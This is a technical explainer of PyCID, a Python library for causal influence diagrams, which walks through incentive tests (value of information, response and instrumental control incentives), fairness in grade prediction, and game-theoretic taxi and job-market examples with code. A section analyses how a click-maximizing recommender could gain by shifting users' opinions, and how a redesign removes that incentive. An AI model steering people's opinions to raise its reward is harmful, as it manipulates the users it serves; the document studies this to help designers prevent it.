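# PyCID: a Python library for causal influence diagrams and incentive analysis

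## What PyCID is and how a decision problem is entered and solved

PyCID is an open-source Python library for working out what behaviour an objective rewards, given how the variables around an agent are causally connected. An agent is anything that chooses actions to score well on an objective, such as a firm or a trained machine-learning system. A user enters a decision problem as a graph of variables and arrows, marks which variables the agent chooses and which measure its success, and adds probabilities where they are available. From this the library can compute the agent's best policy and the effect of an intervention. It can also find the variables that the agent could have an incentive to observe, respond to or control, and it handles games between several agents.

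Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well under uncertainty. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead takes the objective as fixed and uses the diagram to predict what a system trained on that objective would do. One of its examples is a recommender scored on clicks. The designers want to know whether the system would score higher by shifting a user's opinions, because a user with polarised opinions may click more predictably. Such a prediction assumes that training brings the system close to the best available policy and that the diagram's arrows match the real causes, and PyCID takes both assumptions as given.

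PyCID comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), its researcher Ryan Carey and DeepMind's Tom Everitt founded the group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models and apply the results to AI safety. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) listed thirteen members as of July 2023, including five at Oxford and two at Google DeepMind. The group hosts PyCID's code on GitHub, along with a LaTeX package for drawing causal influence diagrams.

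*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper by six researchers at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Toronto, explains why they wrote their own software. Python already had libraries for Bayesian networks, most prominently pgmpy, but these lacked specific support for decisions and utilities. The researchers found only two Python packages that had it, pyAgrum and PySMILE, both wrappers around C++ libraries. They thought the wrappers were hard to install and awkward to maintain in two languages. The stronger reason was that neither package covered causal diagrams or problems with more than one agent.

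### From a Bayesian network to a decision problem

A PyCID model is a Bayesian network in which some of the nodes belong to an agent. The network itself has two ingredients. One is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are random variables. The other is a conditional probability distribution (CPD) for each node, meaning the rule that gives the node's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the CPDs together gives the probability of any complete state of the network:

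Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Fox's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024), illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The season takes four values and each of the other variables takes two, so a full table of joint probabilities has 64 entries, of which 63 are free. The network needs only 17 free numbers: three for the season, four each for rain, sprinkler and wetness, and two for slipperiness.

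The saving comes from the missing arrows, which also determine which variables can carry information about which others. The test for this is d-separation, which checks whether the variables already known block every path between two variables. A path can follow arrows in either direction.

In the chain rain → wet → slippery, rain is evidence about slipperiness, but once we know the pavement is wet, learning that it rained tells us nothing more about whether it is slippery. Knowing the middle variable blocks the path. In the fork sprinkler ← season → rain, the sprinkler is evidence about rain only because both depend on the season, so knowing the season also blocks the path. A collider is a variable where two arrows meet, such as wet in sprinkler → wet ← rain. This path starts out blocked, and learning that the pavement is wet opens it. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, rain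 becomes the more likely explanation. Learning that the pavement is slippery also opens the path, because slippery is a descendant of the collider.

A set of known variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent, given that set, in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If a path stays open, X and Y are dependent in at least one such distribution, but perhaps not in the one a user has in mind. Likewise, PyCID's graph-based tests can show that some model with a given graph behaves in a certain way, but not that a particular model does.

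The arrows so far need only record associations, but in a causal Bayesian network they stand for causal links, so one can calculate the effect of an intervention. Fixing the sprinkler to "on" deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, sets the sprinkler's value and leaves every other CPD unchanged. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, while someone who switches it on does not, though the pavement still gets wet. A soft intervention replaces a variable's CPD with another CPD instead of a constant.

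A causal influence diagram (CID) is a directed acyclic graph with causal arrows, whose nodes are chance, decision or utility variables. Utility nodes have no children. An arrow into a decision node is an information link. Before deciding, the agent sees only the variables that have such a link to the decision.

Adding domains and CPDs to a CID turns it into a causal influence model (CIM). Every variable gets a domain, a finite list of possible values, which must be real numbers for utility variables. Every chance and utility variable also gets a CPD. Decision variables get only a domain, because the agent chooses their distributions. A policy specifies an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for everything the agent might observe at each of its decisions. Once a policy is in place, the CIM is an ordinary causal Bayesian network. The agent's expected utility is the sum of the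 expected values of its utility nodes, and an optimal policy maximizes this sum.

### A model with three variables

The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* package page introduces the library with a problem small enough to check by hand. A variable S is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees S and chooses D, which is also −1 or 1. Its utility U is the product S × D. The command `python3 -m pip install pycid` installs the library. The code below follows the syntax of version 0.8.

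```python
import pycid

edges = [("S", "D"), ("S", "U"), ("D", "U")]
cid = pycid.CID(edges, decisions=["D"], utilities=["U"])
```

The list of edges defines the graph. Each pair is an arrow from the first name to the second, and PyCID creates a node when its name first appears in a pair. The other two arguments mark D as a decision and U as a utility. S appears in neither of them, so PyCID treats it as a chance variable. The pair `("S", "D")` is the information link. Calling `cid.draw()` plots the graph, with a rectangle for the decision and a diamond for the utility.

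The method `add_cpds` supplies the numbers:

```python
cid.add_cpds(
    S=pycid.discrete_uniform([-1, 1]),
    D=[-1, 1],
    U=lambda S, D: S * D,
)
```

S takes a distribution, D takes only a list of permitted actions, and U takes a Python function of its parents. The function's argument names must match the parents' names, including capitalization, so code from the 2021 paper, which uses lower-case argument names, fails here.

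Before running the solver it is worth working out the answer. Let p be the probability that the agent picks D = 1 when it sees S = 1, and q the probability that it picks D = 1 when it sees S = −1. Every possible policy, random or not, is a pair (p, q). When S = 1 the utility equals D, whose expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. When S = −1 the utility equals −D, with expected value (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. Each case has probability one half, so

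expected utility = ½(2p − 1) + ½(1 − 2q) = p − q.

The largest value of p − q is 1, reached only when p = 1 and q = 0. The agent should therefore copy what it sees, setting D = S. Doing the opposite, D = −S, earns −1. Any policy that ignores S, such as tossing a coin, has p = q and earns 0.

PyCID finds the same policy with `solve`, which returns a dictionary holding one decision rule for each decision node. Here the dictionary has a single entry, and its rule assigns action −1 to the observation −1 and action 1 to the observation 1. The next step adds that rule to the model as D's CPD, so that the model has a complete set of distributions and `expected_utility` has something to evaluate:

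```python
solution = cid.solve()
cid.add_cpds(solution["D"])

cid.expected_utility({})                         # 1
cid.expected_utility({}, intervention={"D": 1})  # 0
cid.expected_utility({"D": 1})                   # 1
```

The first call gives the same result as the hand calculation. The second uses an intervention to fix D at 1, regardless of what the agent would have chosen. The arrow from S to D then no longer matters, and U equals S, whose average over −1 and 1 is 0.

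The second and third calls differ only in where `{"D": 1}` appears, but they return different results. The first argument of `expected_utility` is a context, which is a set of observed facts. Under the policy D = S, observing the agent choose 1 implies that S was 1, so U is certainly 1, whereas forcing the agent to choose 1 gives no information about S. A user who wants to know what would happen if an overseer overrode a system's action, but enters the override as a context, will get the wrong number and no error message.

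A context and an intervention can also be combined. With the context S = −1 and the intervention D = 1, the expected utility is −1, because the intervention forces the agent to choose 1 when that is the wrong action.

Counterfactual questions, such as what U would have been on a given occasion had D been different, require a structural causal influence model (SCIM), in which all randomness is confined to separate background variables. Fox describes PyCID as covering associations and interventions, the two levels below counterfactuals in Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions.

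### Other ways to enter a distribution

The example uses three kinds of entry, and PyCID accepts several more. `pycid.bernoulli(0.8)` describes a variable that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A function can return a dictionary of outcomes and probabilities instead of a single value. Fox uses this to enter a robot that breaks something one time in three when it moves quickly and never when it moves slowly. Users can also supply an existing probability table as a pgmpy object.

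For a relationship that holds most of the time there is `noisy_copy`. The line below makes the utility in the example unreliable:

```python
cid.add_cpds(U=lambda S, D: pycid.noisy_copy(
    S * D, probability=0.7, domain=[-1, 1]))
```

U now equals S × D with probability 0.7 and −S × D with probability 0.3. A correct choice gives an average utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and a wrong one gives −0.4, so the expected utility of a policy becomes 0.4(p − q). The optimal policy is still D = S, with an expected utility of 0.4.

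### What happens inside

In PyCID, `CausalBayesianNetwork` extends pgmpy's class for Bayesian networks with interventions, expected values and plotting. `MACIDBase` inherits from it and adds what any decision problem needs, such as methods for finding optimal decision rules and calculating an agent's expected utility. `CID`, for one agent, and `MACID`, for several, both inherit from `MACIDBase`. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*, many of the methods were originally in `MACIDBase`, and a later release moved them into a separate class for causal networks. Users can therefore build and query a causal model that contains no decisions.

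The same `CID` class also accepts influence diagrams whose arrows represent only associations. Fox and colleagues permit every method on such a diagram except those that involve interventions. Both kinds of diagram are the same type of object, so the user has to remember which kind they are using.

Users mostly write functions, but pgmpy calculates with tables, and a class named `StochasticFunctionCPD` converts one into the other. It evaluates the function for each combination of parent values and records the result as a column of probabilities. For the original utility, U = S × D, the table looks like this:

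| | S = −1, D = −1 | S = −1, D = 1 | S = 1, D = −1 | S = 1, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the noisy version, each 1 becomes 0.7 and each 0 becomes 0.3. The conversion to a table requires every domain to be finite. A variable with many parents also needs a large table, because ten parents with two values each already give 1,024 columns.

PyCID computes probabilities from the tables using pgmpy's implementation of belief propagation. Ankan and Textor (2024), in *pgmpy*, describe its two stages, calibration and query. Calibration groups the variables into overlapping clusters and passes tables between neighbouring clusters until the clusters match on the variables they share. Each query then needs only a small calculation on the calibrated clusters. The alternative in pgmpy, variable elimination, starts from the evidence and sums out the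 remaining variables one at a time, starting over for every query. Belief propagation can be much faster for many queries on one model because calibration does not need repeating. Both methods are exact but can become intractable on large networks.

In the three-variable example, every node is linked to every other, so a single cluster contains all three. Under the policy D = S, the only states (S, D, U) with nonzero probability are (−1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Each has probability one half and utility 1, so the expected utility is 1. After the intervention D = 1, the two possible states are (−1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1), again equally likely, so the expected utility is 0.

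### What needs the graph and what needs the numbers

Much of PyCID works without probabilities. Given only the edge list and the labels for decisions and utilities, it can draw the diagram, trace open and blocked paths, and test for d-separation and four kinds of incentive. In games, it can also find which decisions depend strategically on which others. This is useful for a system that nobody has built yet, where a designer may be confident about what influences what but have no basis for assigning probabilities.

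PyCID needs the full model to find an optimal policy, compute expected utilities, measure the size of an intervention's effect, find equilibria in games, or calculate how much a piece of information is worth to the agent.

The two kinds of answer can differ for the same diagram. Suppose the utility function in the example becomes `lambda S, D: D` and the edge list stays the same. The best policy is then D = 1 regardless of S, which gives a utility of 1, and the agent would do equally well without seeing S. Under the original function, hiding S forces p = q and reduces the agent's best expected utility from 1 to 0. A test that uses only the graph gives the same result for both models, which is that seeing S could increase the agent's expected utility.

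## How PyCID finds an agent's incentives from the graph

PyCID has graph tests for four properties of a variable. Value of information (VoI) is the expected utility an agent would gain by seeing the variable before it decides, and value of control (VoC) is what it would gain by setting the variable. A response incentive (RI) is present when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to changes in the variable. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) is present when the decision's influence on the variable affects the agent's utility.

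Decision analysts have used VoI and VoC for decades, but both describe what an agent would benefit from knowing or controlling, whether or not it can. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a chess program and a pilot. The program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, although no move can make that happen. The pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the sensors were broken. RI and ICI cover only variables that the agent can respond to or influence.

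An example from Everitt and colleagues shows how the tests work. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades but does not want it to treat applicants differently by race or gender. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. In this hypothetical cohort, gender affects none of these.

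```python
grades = pycid.CID(
    [("R", "HS"), ("HS", "E"), ("E", "Gr"), ("Gr", "Ac"),
     ("HS", "P"), ("Ge", "P"), ("P", "Ac")],
    decisions=["P"], utilities=["Ac"])
```

R is race, HS is high school, E is education, Gr is the true grade and Ge is gender. The decision P is the predicted grade, and the utility Ac is the prediction's accuracy.

### The requisite graph

The tests for VoI, RI and VoC all depend on separating useful observations from useless ones. Take an observation X, meaning a variable with an information link to the decision D. X is requisite if it is d-connected to some utility node downstream of D, given D and everything else the agent observes:

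X is requisite if X ⊥̸ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

Here Pa_D is the set of observations, U_D is the set of utility nodes that D can affect, and ⊥̸ means "not d-separated from". If X is not requisite, then for any given action it gives no information about the utility beyond what the agent already knows, and at least one optimal policy ignores it. Deleting the information links from all non-requisite observations produces the requisite graph.

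The grade predictor observes high school (HS) and gender (Ge). High school is requisite because its path to accuracy, HS → E → Gr → Ac, stays open when gender and the prediction (P) are known. Gender is not requisite, because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked when high school and the prediction are known. Knowing the prediction blocks Ge → P → Ac. On Ge → P ← HS → E → Gr → Ac, the prediction is a collider, so knowing it opens the path at P, but knowing the high school blocks the path at HS. The requisite graph therefore omits the arrow from Ge to P.

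### What the agent would want to see, and what it responds to

The VoI of X compares the agent's best result with and without an information link:

VoI(X) = max expected utility with X → D − max expected utility without X → D

A graph admits value of information (VoI) for a node X at a decision D if X is requisite once the link X → D is in place. X cannot be a descendant of D, because the link would then create a cycle. To apply this criterion, `admits_voi(grades, "P", node)` has to check that `node` is not a descendant of `"P"`, add the link if it is missing, and test whether the observation is requisite.

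That leaves five candidates in the grade example. High school passes and gender fails, as above. Education passes because the path E → Gr → Ac is open, and the true grade passes because it has a direct arrow to accuracy. Race fails because it is linked to grades only through high school, which is already an input to the predictor. `admits_voi_list(grades, "P")` returns high school, education and grade.

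Defining an RI requires counterfactuals, and therefore a structural causal influence model. Let ε be one setting of all the background variables, which fixes everything that happens on one occasion. D(ε) is the decision the agent makes on that occasion, and D_x(ε) is the decision it would have made had the chance variable X been set to x. The model has an RI on X if, under every optimal policy, D_x(ε) differs from D(ε) for some x and some ε.

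A graph admits an RI on X if the requisite graph contains a directed path from X to the decision. The function `admits_ri(grades, "P", node)` tests for such a path. High school has the path HS → P, and race has the path R → HS → P. Gender has no path because its only arrow is missing from the requisite graph. Education and the true grade have no path either, so the predictor cannot react to them, although it would benefit from knowing them. Seeing race directly would not help the predictor, but it may still respond to race through the high school.

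A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies in a single-decision model are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the model has an RI on it. Unfairness is still possible without an RI. For example, a predictor with gender as an input could discriminate by gender even though accuracy never requires it to.

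Their remedy is to withhold the high school from the predictor:

```python
grades.remove_edge("HS", "P")
pycid.admits_ri_list(grades, "P")   # []
```

The predictor now has only gender as input, which is unrelated to grades, so the requisite graph has no information links left and no variable admits an RI. The predictor is also less accurate. Suppose race, high school, education and grade are each 0 or 1, with both values of race equally likely. The high school matches race with probability 0.8, education always matches the school, and the grade matches education with probability 0.9. A predictor given the high school predicts a grade of the same value and is right 90% of the time. Without the school, it can only guess and is right half the time. The university therefore loses 0.4 in accuracy, which is the VoI of the high school.

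### What the agent would want to set, and what it can use

For VoC, the agent may replace a variable's CPD with any other CPD that uses the same parents:

VoC(X) = max expected utility when the agent also chooses X's CPD − max expected utility in the original model

A graph admits VoC for a non-decision node X if its requisite graph has a directed path from X to a utility node. Using the original graph would give too many positives. For example, it has the path Ge → P → Ac, but setting an applicant's gender could improve accuracy only by changing the prediction, which the predictor already chooses. For the graph before the redesign, `admits_voc(cid, node)` returns `True` for race, high school, education, grade and accuracy. The predictor could score better if it set students' grades, for instance, even though its prediction has no effect on them.

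An ICI requires that the agent can reach the variable. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}. First find X_d, the value that X would have taken had the agent chosen action d. Then put that value into the model, leave the agent's actual decision in place everywhere else, and read off the utility. Carey and colleagues define the incentive as present if, for every optimal policy, there is some observation o with positive probability and some alternative action d for which

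E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a node X if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. `admits_ici(cid, "P", node)` checks for such a path from the decision `"P"` in the original graph, without removing any links. X can be either end of the path, so the decision and the utility nodes it affects also count.

The proof, in outline, has two cases. If no such path exists, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the two expectations are always equal. If a path does exist, we can build a model in which D is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal action is D = 1, with utility 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under D = 0, every later variable on the path becomes 0, including the utility. So at least one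 model with that graph has the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to the recommender scored on clicks:

```python
rec = pycid.CID(
    [("P", "C"), ("P", "I"), ("I", "C"),
     ("O", "I"), ("O", "M"), ("M", "P")],
    decisions=["P"], utilities=["C"])
pycid.admits_ici_list(rec, "P")     # I, P and C
```

The system cannot observe the user's original opinions, O, so it relies on an approximate model of them, M. The posts, P, affect the user's later opinions, I, and both affect clicks, C. The graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the user's later opinions because of the path P → I → C.

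The designers cannot remove the arrow from posts to opinions, but they can change what they reward. In the redesign, a separately trained model predicts clicks from M and the posts, and the recommender's utility is this prediction, PC:

```python
rec2 = pycid.CID(
    [("P", "PC"), ("M", "PC"), ("P", "I"),
     ("O", "I"), ("O", "M"), ("M", "P")],
    decisions=["P"], utilities=["PC"])
pycid.admits_ici_list(rec2, "P")    # P and PC
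```

Applying all four criteria to both graphs shows what else changes. Where an entry has an arrow, the redesign changes the result:

| Variable | VoI | RI | VoC | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions (O) | yes → no | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinions (M) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Later opinions (I) | no | no | yes → no | yes → no |
| Clicks (C), then predicted clicks (PC) | no | no | yes | yes |

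The redesigned system can still tailor posts to the user, since O and M keep their RIs. It no longer benefits from knowing more about the user's true opinions than M contains, or from changing them.

The diagram holds only if the predicted clicks are independent of the opinion changes that the posts cause. Carey and colleagues suggest training the click model on users who each saw a single post, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another. They also warn that if a proxy variable is correlated with opinions and has an ICI, the recommender may behave as if it were steering opinions. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) replaces the predicted clicks with the clicks a user would hypothetically give if they had seen inert posts, which leave their preferences unchanged. A designer can't observe these clicks directly and has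 to infer them under further assumptions.

### Why "admits" is weaker than "has"

Researchers have proved all four criteria sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Sound means if a test returns `False`, no model with that graph has the incentive. Complete means if a test returns `True`, at least one model with that graph has it, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more incentives.

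The soundness of the VoI criterion was already known and follows from d-separation. Completeness was harder to prove, because X and the utility can be dependent without this affecting the agent's maximum expected utility. Everitt and colleagues proved it by constructing, for every graph that satisfies the criterion, a model in which observing X increases that maximum.

A positive result therefore says little about any one model. In the earlier three-variable example, where the agent sees S and U = S × D, S is requisite and has a direct arrow to U, so the graph admits both VoI and VoC for S. Now keep D in {−1, 1} and compare two versions, one in which S is −1 or 1 with equal probability and one in which it is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

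| | S in {−1, 1} | S in {0, 1} |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected utility when the agent sees S | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best expected utility when it does not | 0 | 0.5 |
| **VoI of S** | **1** | **0** |
| Best expected utility when it sees and sets S | 1 | 1 |
| **VoC of S** | **0** | **0.5** |

With S in {−1, 1}, an agent that sees S already gets the maximum utility, so it gains nothing from setting S. With S in {0, 1}, D = 1 is always at least as good as the alternative, so seeing S doesn't help the agent, but setting S to 1 would double its expected utility. Only the {−1, 1} version has an RI on S, because its one optimal policy is D = S. In the {0, 1} version, the agent can ignore S and still do as well as possible.

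The function `quantitative_voi` confirms the zero for the second version:

```python
cid.add_cpds(
    S=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    D=[-1, 1],
    U=lambda S, D: S * D,
)
pycid.admits_voi(cid, "D", "S")        # True
pycid.quantitative_voi(cid, "D", "S")  # 0
```

The same distinction affects the fairness argument. Fox and colleagues write that an RI on a sensitive attribute implies that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair. This is true of a model that has the RI, but `admits_ri` shows only that the graph admits one. Suppose every high school in the grade example provided an equally good education. The graph would be the same and `admits_ri` would still return `True` for race, yet a predictor that gave every applicant the same grade would be optimal and fair. To show that unfairness improves accuracy, a user needs the model's parameters as well as its graph.

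A negative result is firmer. When `admits_ri` returns `False` for gender, at least one optimal policy ignores gender. But policies that use gender may be equally good, and training could settle on one of those.

Carey leaves open how often a model has an incentive that its graph admits, but suggests a possible answer by analogy with d-separation, where an open path means dependence in almost all models. The analogy fails for VoI, at least. If D = 1 is clearly better than D = −1 whatever the value of S, it remains better after small changes to the model's parameters. The VoI of S then stays at exactly zero, so models without the incentive are not rare exceptions.

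### Influence as a side effect

Removing the ICI does not stop the redesigned recommender from changing people's opinions, a problem Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised in *Counterfactual control incentives*. The problem is worst when opinions and the rewarded quantity are statistically dependent, because a system can then learn to act much as a deliberate manipulator would. A commenter on the piece noted that the diagram still has an arrow from posts to later opinions, which is a clear warning that influence may occur. In the commenter's view, the redesign makes the system short-sighted, so it puts less effort into manipulating opinions than a click-maximizer would but can still shift them by accident.

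Everitt and colleagues accept that the ICI leaves out side effects. They intend it to pick out variables that the agent controls as a means to its utility, and they renamed the 2020 paper's "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear. This answers the objection to the definition, but a designer who wants opinions to stay as they are cannot take the absence of an ICI as evidence that they will.

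*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the later version of the 2020 paper and a chapter of Carey's thesis, adds the concept of an impact incentive for this purpose. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from the value it would take under some baseline policy. A graph admits one if the variable and at least one utility node are descendants of the decision. Later opinions and predicted clicks both descend from the choice of posts, so the redesigned recommender admits an impact incentive on opinions. Fox and colleagues list no PyCID function for this criterion, but a user can check it by looking for directed paths from the decision to the variable and to a utility node.

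Which concept to use depends on what the designer wants to prevent. Carey notes that users may discover new interests through a recommender, which may be welcome as long as the system is not aiming for it. In that case, removing the ICI is enough. If the designer wants to prevent any drift, penalizing the system for moving opinions away from a baseline is more suitable. This creates a new ICI on opinions, because the system now gains by holding them in place.

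The result also depends on where the user draws the agent's boundary. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a system that estimates the expected reward of each action in the current state and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, the graph admits an ICI on the next state, because the action affects the next state, which affects the reward. If the utility node is the system's own estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action, the graph doesn't admit that ICI. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its effects on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its reward.

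### More than one decision

Fox and colleagues present all four tests for diagrams with a single decision. When a diagram has several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock whose combination is 9, 9. If the agent has already set the first digit to 9, it has an ICI on the second digit. It has no ICI on the second digit if it has set the first to 8, because the lock will not open whatever it does next.

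Carey proves that the single-decision criteria can still rule incentives out. The analyst picks one decision, relabels all the others as chance nodes and runs the test. If the graph does not admit an RI or ICI at that decision, none exists there, whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. In PyCID, the analyst builds a second `CID` from the same edges, with only the chosen decision in the `decisions` list. A positive result is weaker than in a graph with a single decision, since the incentive might appear only when the agent chooses badly at its other decisions.

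To get around the limit, Everitt and colleagues also suggest modelling the choice of an entire policy as one decision. In a Markov decision process, where an agent acts repeatedly and each action affects the next state, the single decision node then represents the rule the agent will follow throughout, and the resulting states and actions become chance nodes downstream of it. This model suits questions about control, because the test can find an ICI on any later state that leads to reward. It is less useful for questions about information because the agent chooses its policy before it observes anything. The states it will later react to are therefore all descendants of the decision, and none of them can admit VoI or an RI.

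## How PyCID analyses games between several agents

A single agent's best policy depends only on the model, but when several agents make decisions, each agent's best policy also depends on the others' policies. PyCID represents these games as multi-agent causal influence diagrams (MACIDs), which assign each decision and utility node to one agent and leave chance nodes unassigned. Each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its own utility nodes.

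Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the non-causal version, the multi-agent influence diagram, in the early 2000s. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, worked out how to split these diagrams into subgames and put the method into PyCID. One of their examples has two self-driving taxis, run by rival companies, on a road with an expensive hotel and a cheap one. Taxi 1 chooses where to wait. Taxi 2 sees this and then makes its own choice. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at one hotel compete for the same guests. The payoffs, with taxi 1's first, are:

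| | Taxi 2: expensive | Taxi 2: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi 1: expensive** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Taxi 1: cheap** | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The code differs from a single-agent model only in its use of dictionaries to record who owns what:

```python
taxi = pycid.MACID(
    [("D1", "D2"), ("D1", "U1"), ("D1", "U2"),
     ("D2", "U1"), ("D2", "U2")],
    agent_decisions={1: ["D1"], 2: ["D2"]},
    agent_utilities={1: ["U1"], 2: ["U2"]})

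pay = {("e", "e"): 2, ("e", "c"): 5, ("c", "e"): 3, ("c", "c"): 1}
taxi.add_cpds(
    D1=["e", "c"], D2=["e", "c"],
    U1=lambda D1, D2: pay[D1, D2],
    U2=lambda D1, D2: pay[D2, D1])
```

### Why not draw a game tree?

Game theorists usually draw a game like this as a tree, with a branch for every action and every chance event, and payoffs at the tips. The tree grows exponentially with the number of variables, whereas the size of a MACID depends mainly on how many parents each variable has.

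Suppose ten firms take turns setting a high or low price. Each firm sees only the previous firm's price, and its profit depends only on that price and its own price. The game tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves with ten payoffs at each, or 10,240 numbers in all. The MACID needs two numbers for the first firm's profit and four for each of the others, for a total of 38. An eleventh firm would double the number of leaves but add only four numbers to the MACID.

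The saving disappears if every payoff depends on every decision. Trees can also suit lopsided games better, such as those in which one move ends play early. Hammond and colleagues show that a multi-agent influence diagram never needs more space than the equivalent tree, provided it stores its probabilities in a branching format. This guarantee does not apply to PyCID, which stores full tables.

### Which decisions depend on which policies

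Before solving a game, it helps to know which policies an agent must take into account. A decision D strategically relies on another decision D′ if a change of policy at D′ can make the best policy at D no longer best. Koller and Milch's graphical test for this is called s-reachability. It adds an extra parent, D̂′, to D′, to represent the choice of policy there. D′ is then s-reachable from D if

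D̂′ ⊥̸ U_D | Pa_D ∪ {D}

where U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D that belong to the same agent as D. This is the d-separation test again, now applied to a policy instead of an observation.

For taxi 1, the path D̂2 → D2 → U1 is open, so its decision relies on taxi 2's policy. For taxi 2, every path from D̂1 is blocked because it runs through D1, which taxi 2 observes, so taxi 2 needs to know where taxi 1 is but not how it decided to go there.

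```python
taxi.is_r_reachable("D1", "D2")      # True
taxi.is_r_reachable("D2", "D1")      # False
pycid.RelevanceGraph(taxi).draw()    # D1 -> D2
```

The method is named after r-reachability, Hammond and colleagues' extension of the test to chance and utility nodes. As with the incentive tests, `True` means only that some model with this graph has the dependence. For example, if the expensive hotel paid taxi 1 more whatever taxi 2 did, taxi 1 could ignore taxi 2's policy, but the test would still return `True`.

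The relevance graph shows the results for all pairs of decisions. In PyCID, an arrow from D1 to D2 means that D1 relies on D2. The arrows point the other way in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023).

An agent may still need to know another agent's policy after seeing its action. Both papers use a job market in which a hard-working or lazy worker decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and the firm wants hard workers. A degree is good evidence of hard work if only hard workers go to university, but no evidence if everyone does, so the hiring system relies on the worker's policy. In the graph, education is a collider between the worker's policy and temperament, so observing it opens the path D̂1 → D1 ← temperament → U2. The worker also relies on the hiring policy, so the relevance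 graph is a cycle.

### Subgames

A subgame is a part of the game that an analyst can solve without knowing the policies outside it. Its nodes must include everything r-reachable from its decisions and every node on a directed path between two of its members. The full game is always a subgame. The taxi game also has a smaller subgame containing D2 and U2, and `taxi.decs_in_each_maid_subgame()` returns `[{'D2'}, {'D1', 'D2'}]`. The analyst has to solve the smaller subgame twice, once for each hotel taxi 1 might choose.

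The job market has no smaller subgame because each decision relies on the other. If the firm instead cares about the degree itself and not about temperament, the hiring system no longer needs to infer anything, so its decision becomes a separate subgame. The equivalent game tree still has no smaller subgame, because the system cannot see the worker's temperament and the tree therefore links branches that differ in temperament. A MACID can thus have more subgames than the equivalent tree, but never fewer.

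### Solving the taxi game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by departing alone. Taxi 1 has two pure policies, meaning policies without randomness. Taxi 2 has four, because it chooses a response to each of taxi 1's actions. For each of taxi 2's policies, we can find taxi 1's best reply and then check whether taxi 2 would want to change its own response to that reply:

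| Taxi 2's policy | Taxi 1 earns at expensive / cheap | Taxi 1's best reply | Taxi 2 earns by keeping / changing its response | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always expensive | 2 / 3 | Cheap | 5 / 1 | Yes |
| Always cheap | 5 / 1 | Expensive | 3 / 2 | Yes |
| Opposite of taxi 1 | 5 / 3 | Expensive | 3 / 2 | Yes |
| Same as taxi 1 | 2 / 1 | Expensive | 2 / 3 | No |

In the first equilibrium, taxi 1 avoids the expensive hotel because taxi 2 would go there regardless. This threat is not credible, because if taxi 1 did go to the expensive hotel, taxi 2 would earn 2 by following it but 3 by going to the cheap hotel.

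A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Taxi 2 must therefore choose the cheap hotel when taxi 1 is at the expensive one (earning 3 rather than 2), and the expensive hotel when taxi 1 is at the cheap one (earning 5 rather than 1). Only the "opposite" policy does both. "Always cheap" makes the wrong choice when taxi 1 is at the cheap hotel, although this doesn't reduce taxi 2's earnings in equilibrium because taxi 1 never goes there. Given the "opposite" policy, taxi 1 chooses the expensive hotel because it earns 5 there and 3 at the cheap one.

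Three methods carry out these calculations in version 0.8:

```python
ne  = taxi.get_ne(solver="enumpure")            # three equilibria
sub = taxi.get_ne_in_sg(decisions_in_sg=["D2"],
                        solver="enumpure")      # D2: opposite of D1
spe = taxi.get_spe(solver="enumpure")           # one equilibrium

taxi.add_cpds(*spe[0])
taxi.expected_utility({}, agent=1)              # 5
taxi.expected_utility({}, agent=2)              # 3
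```

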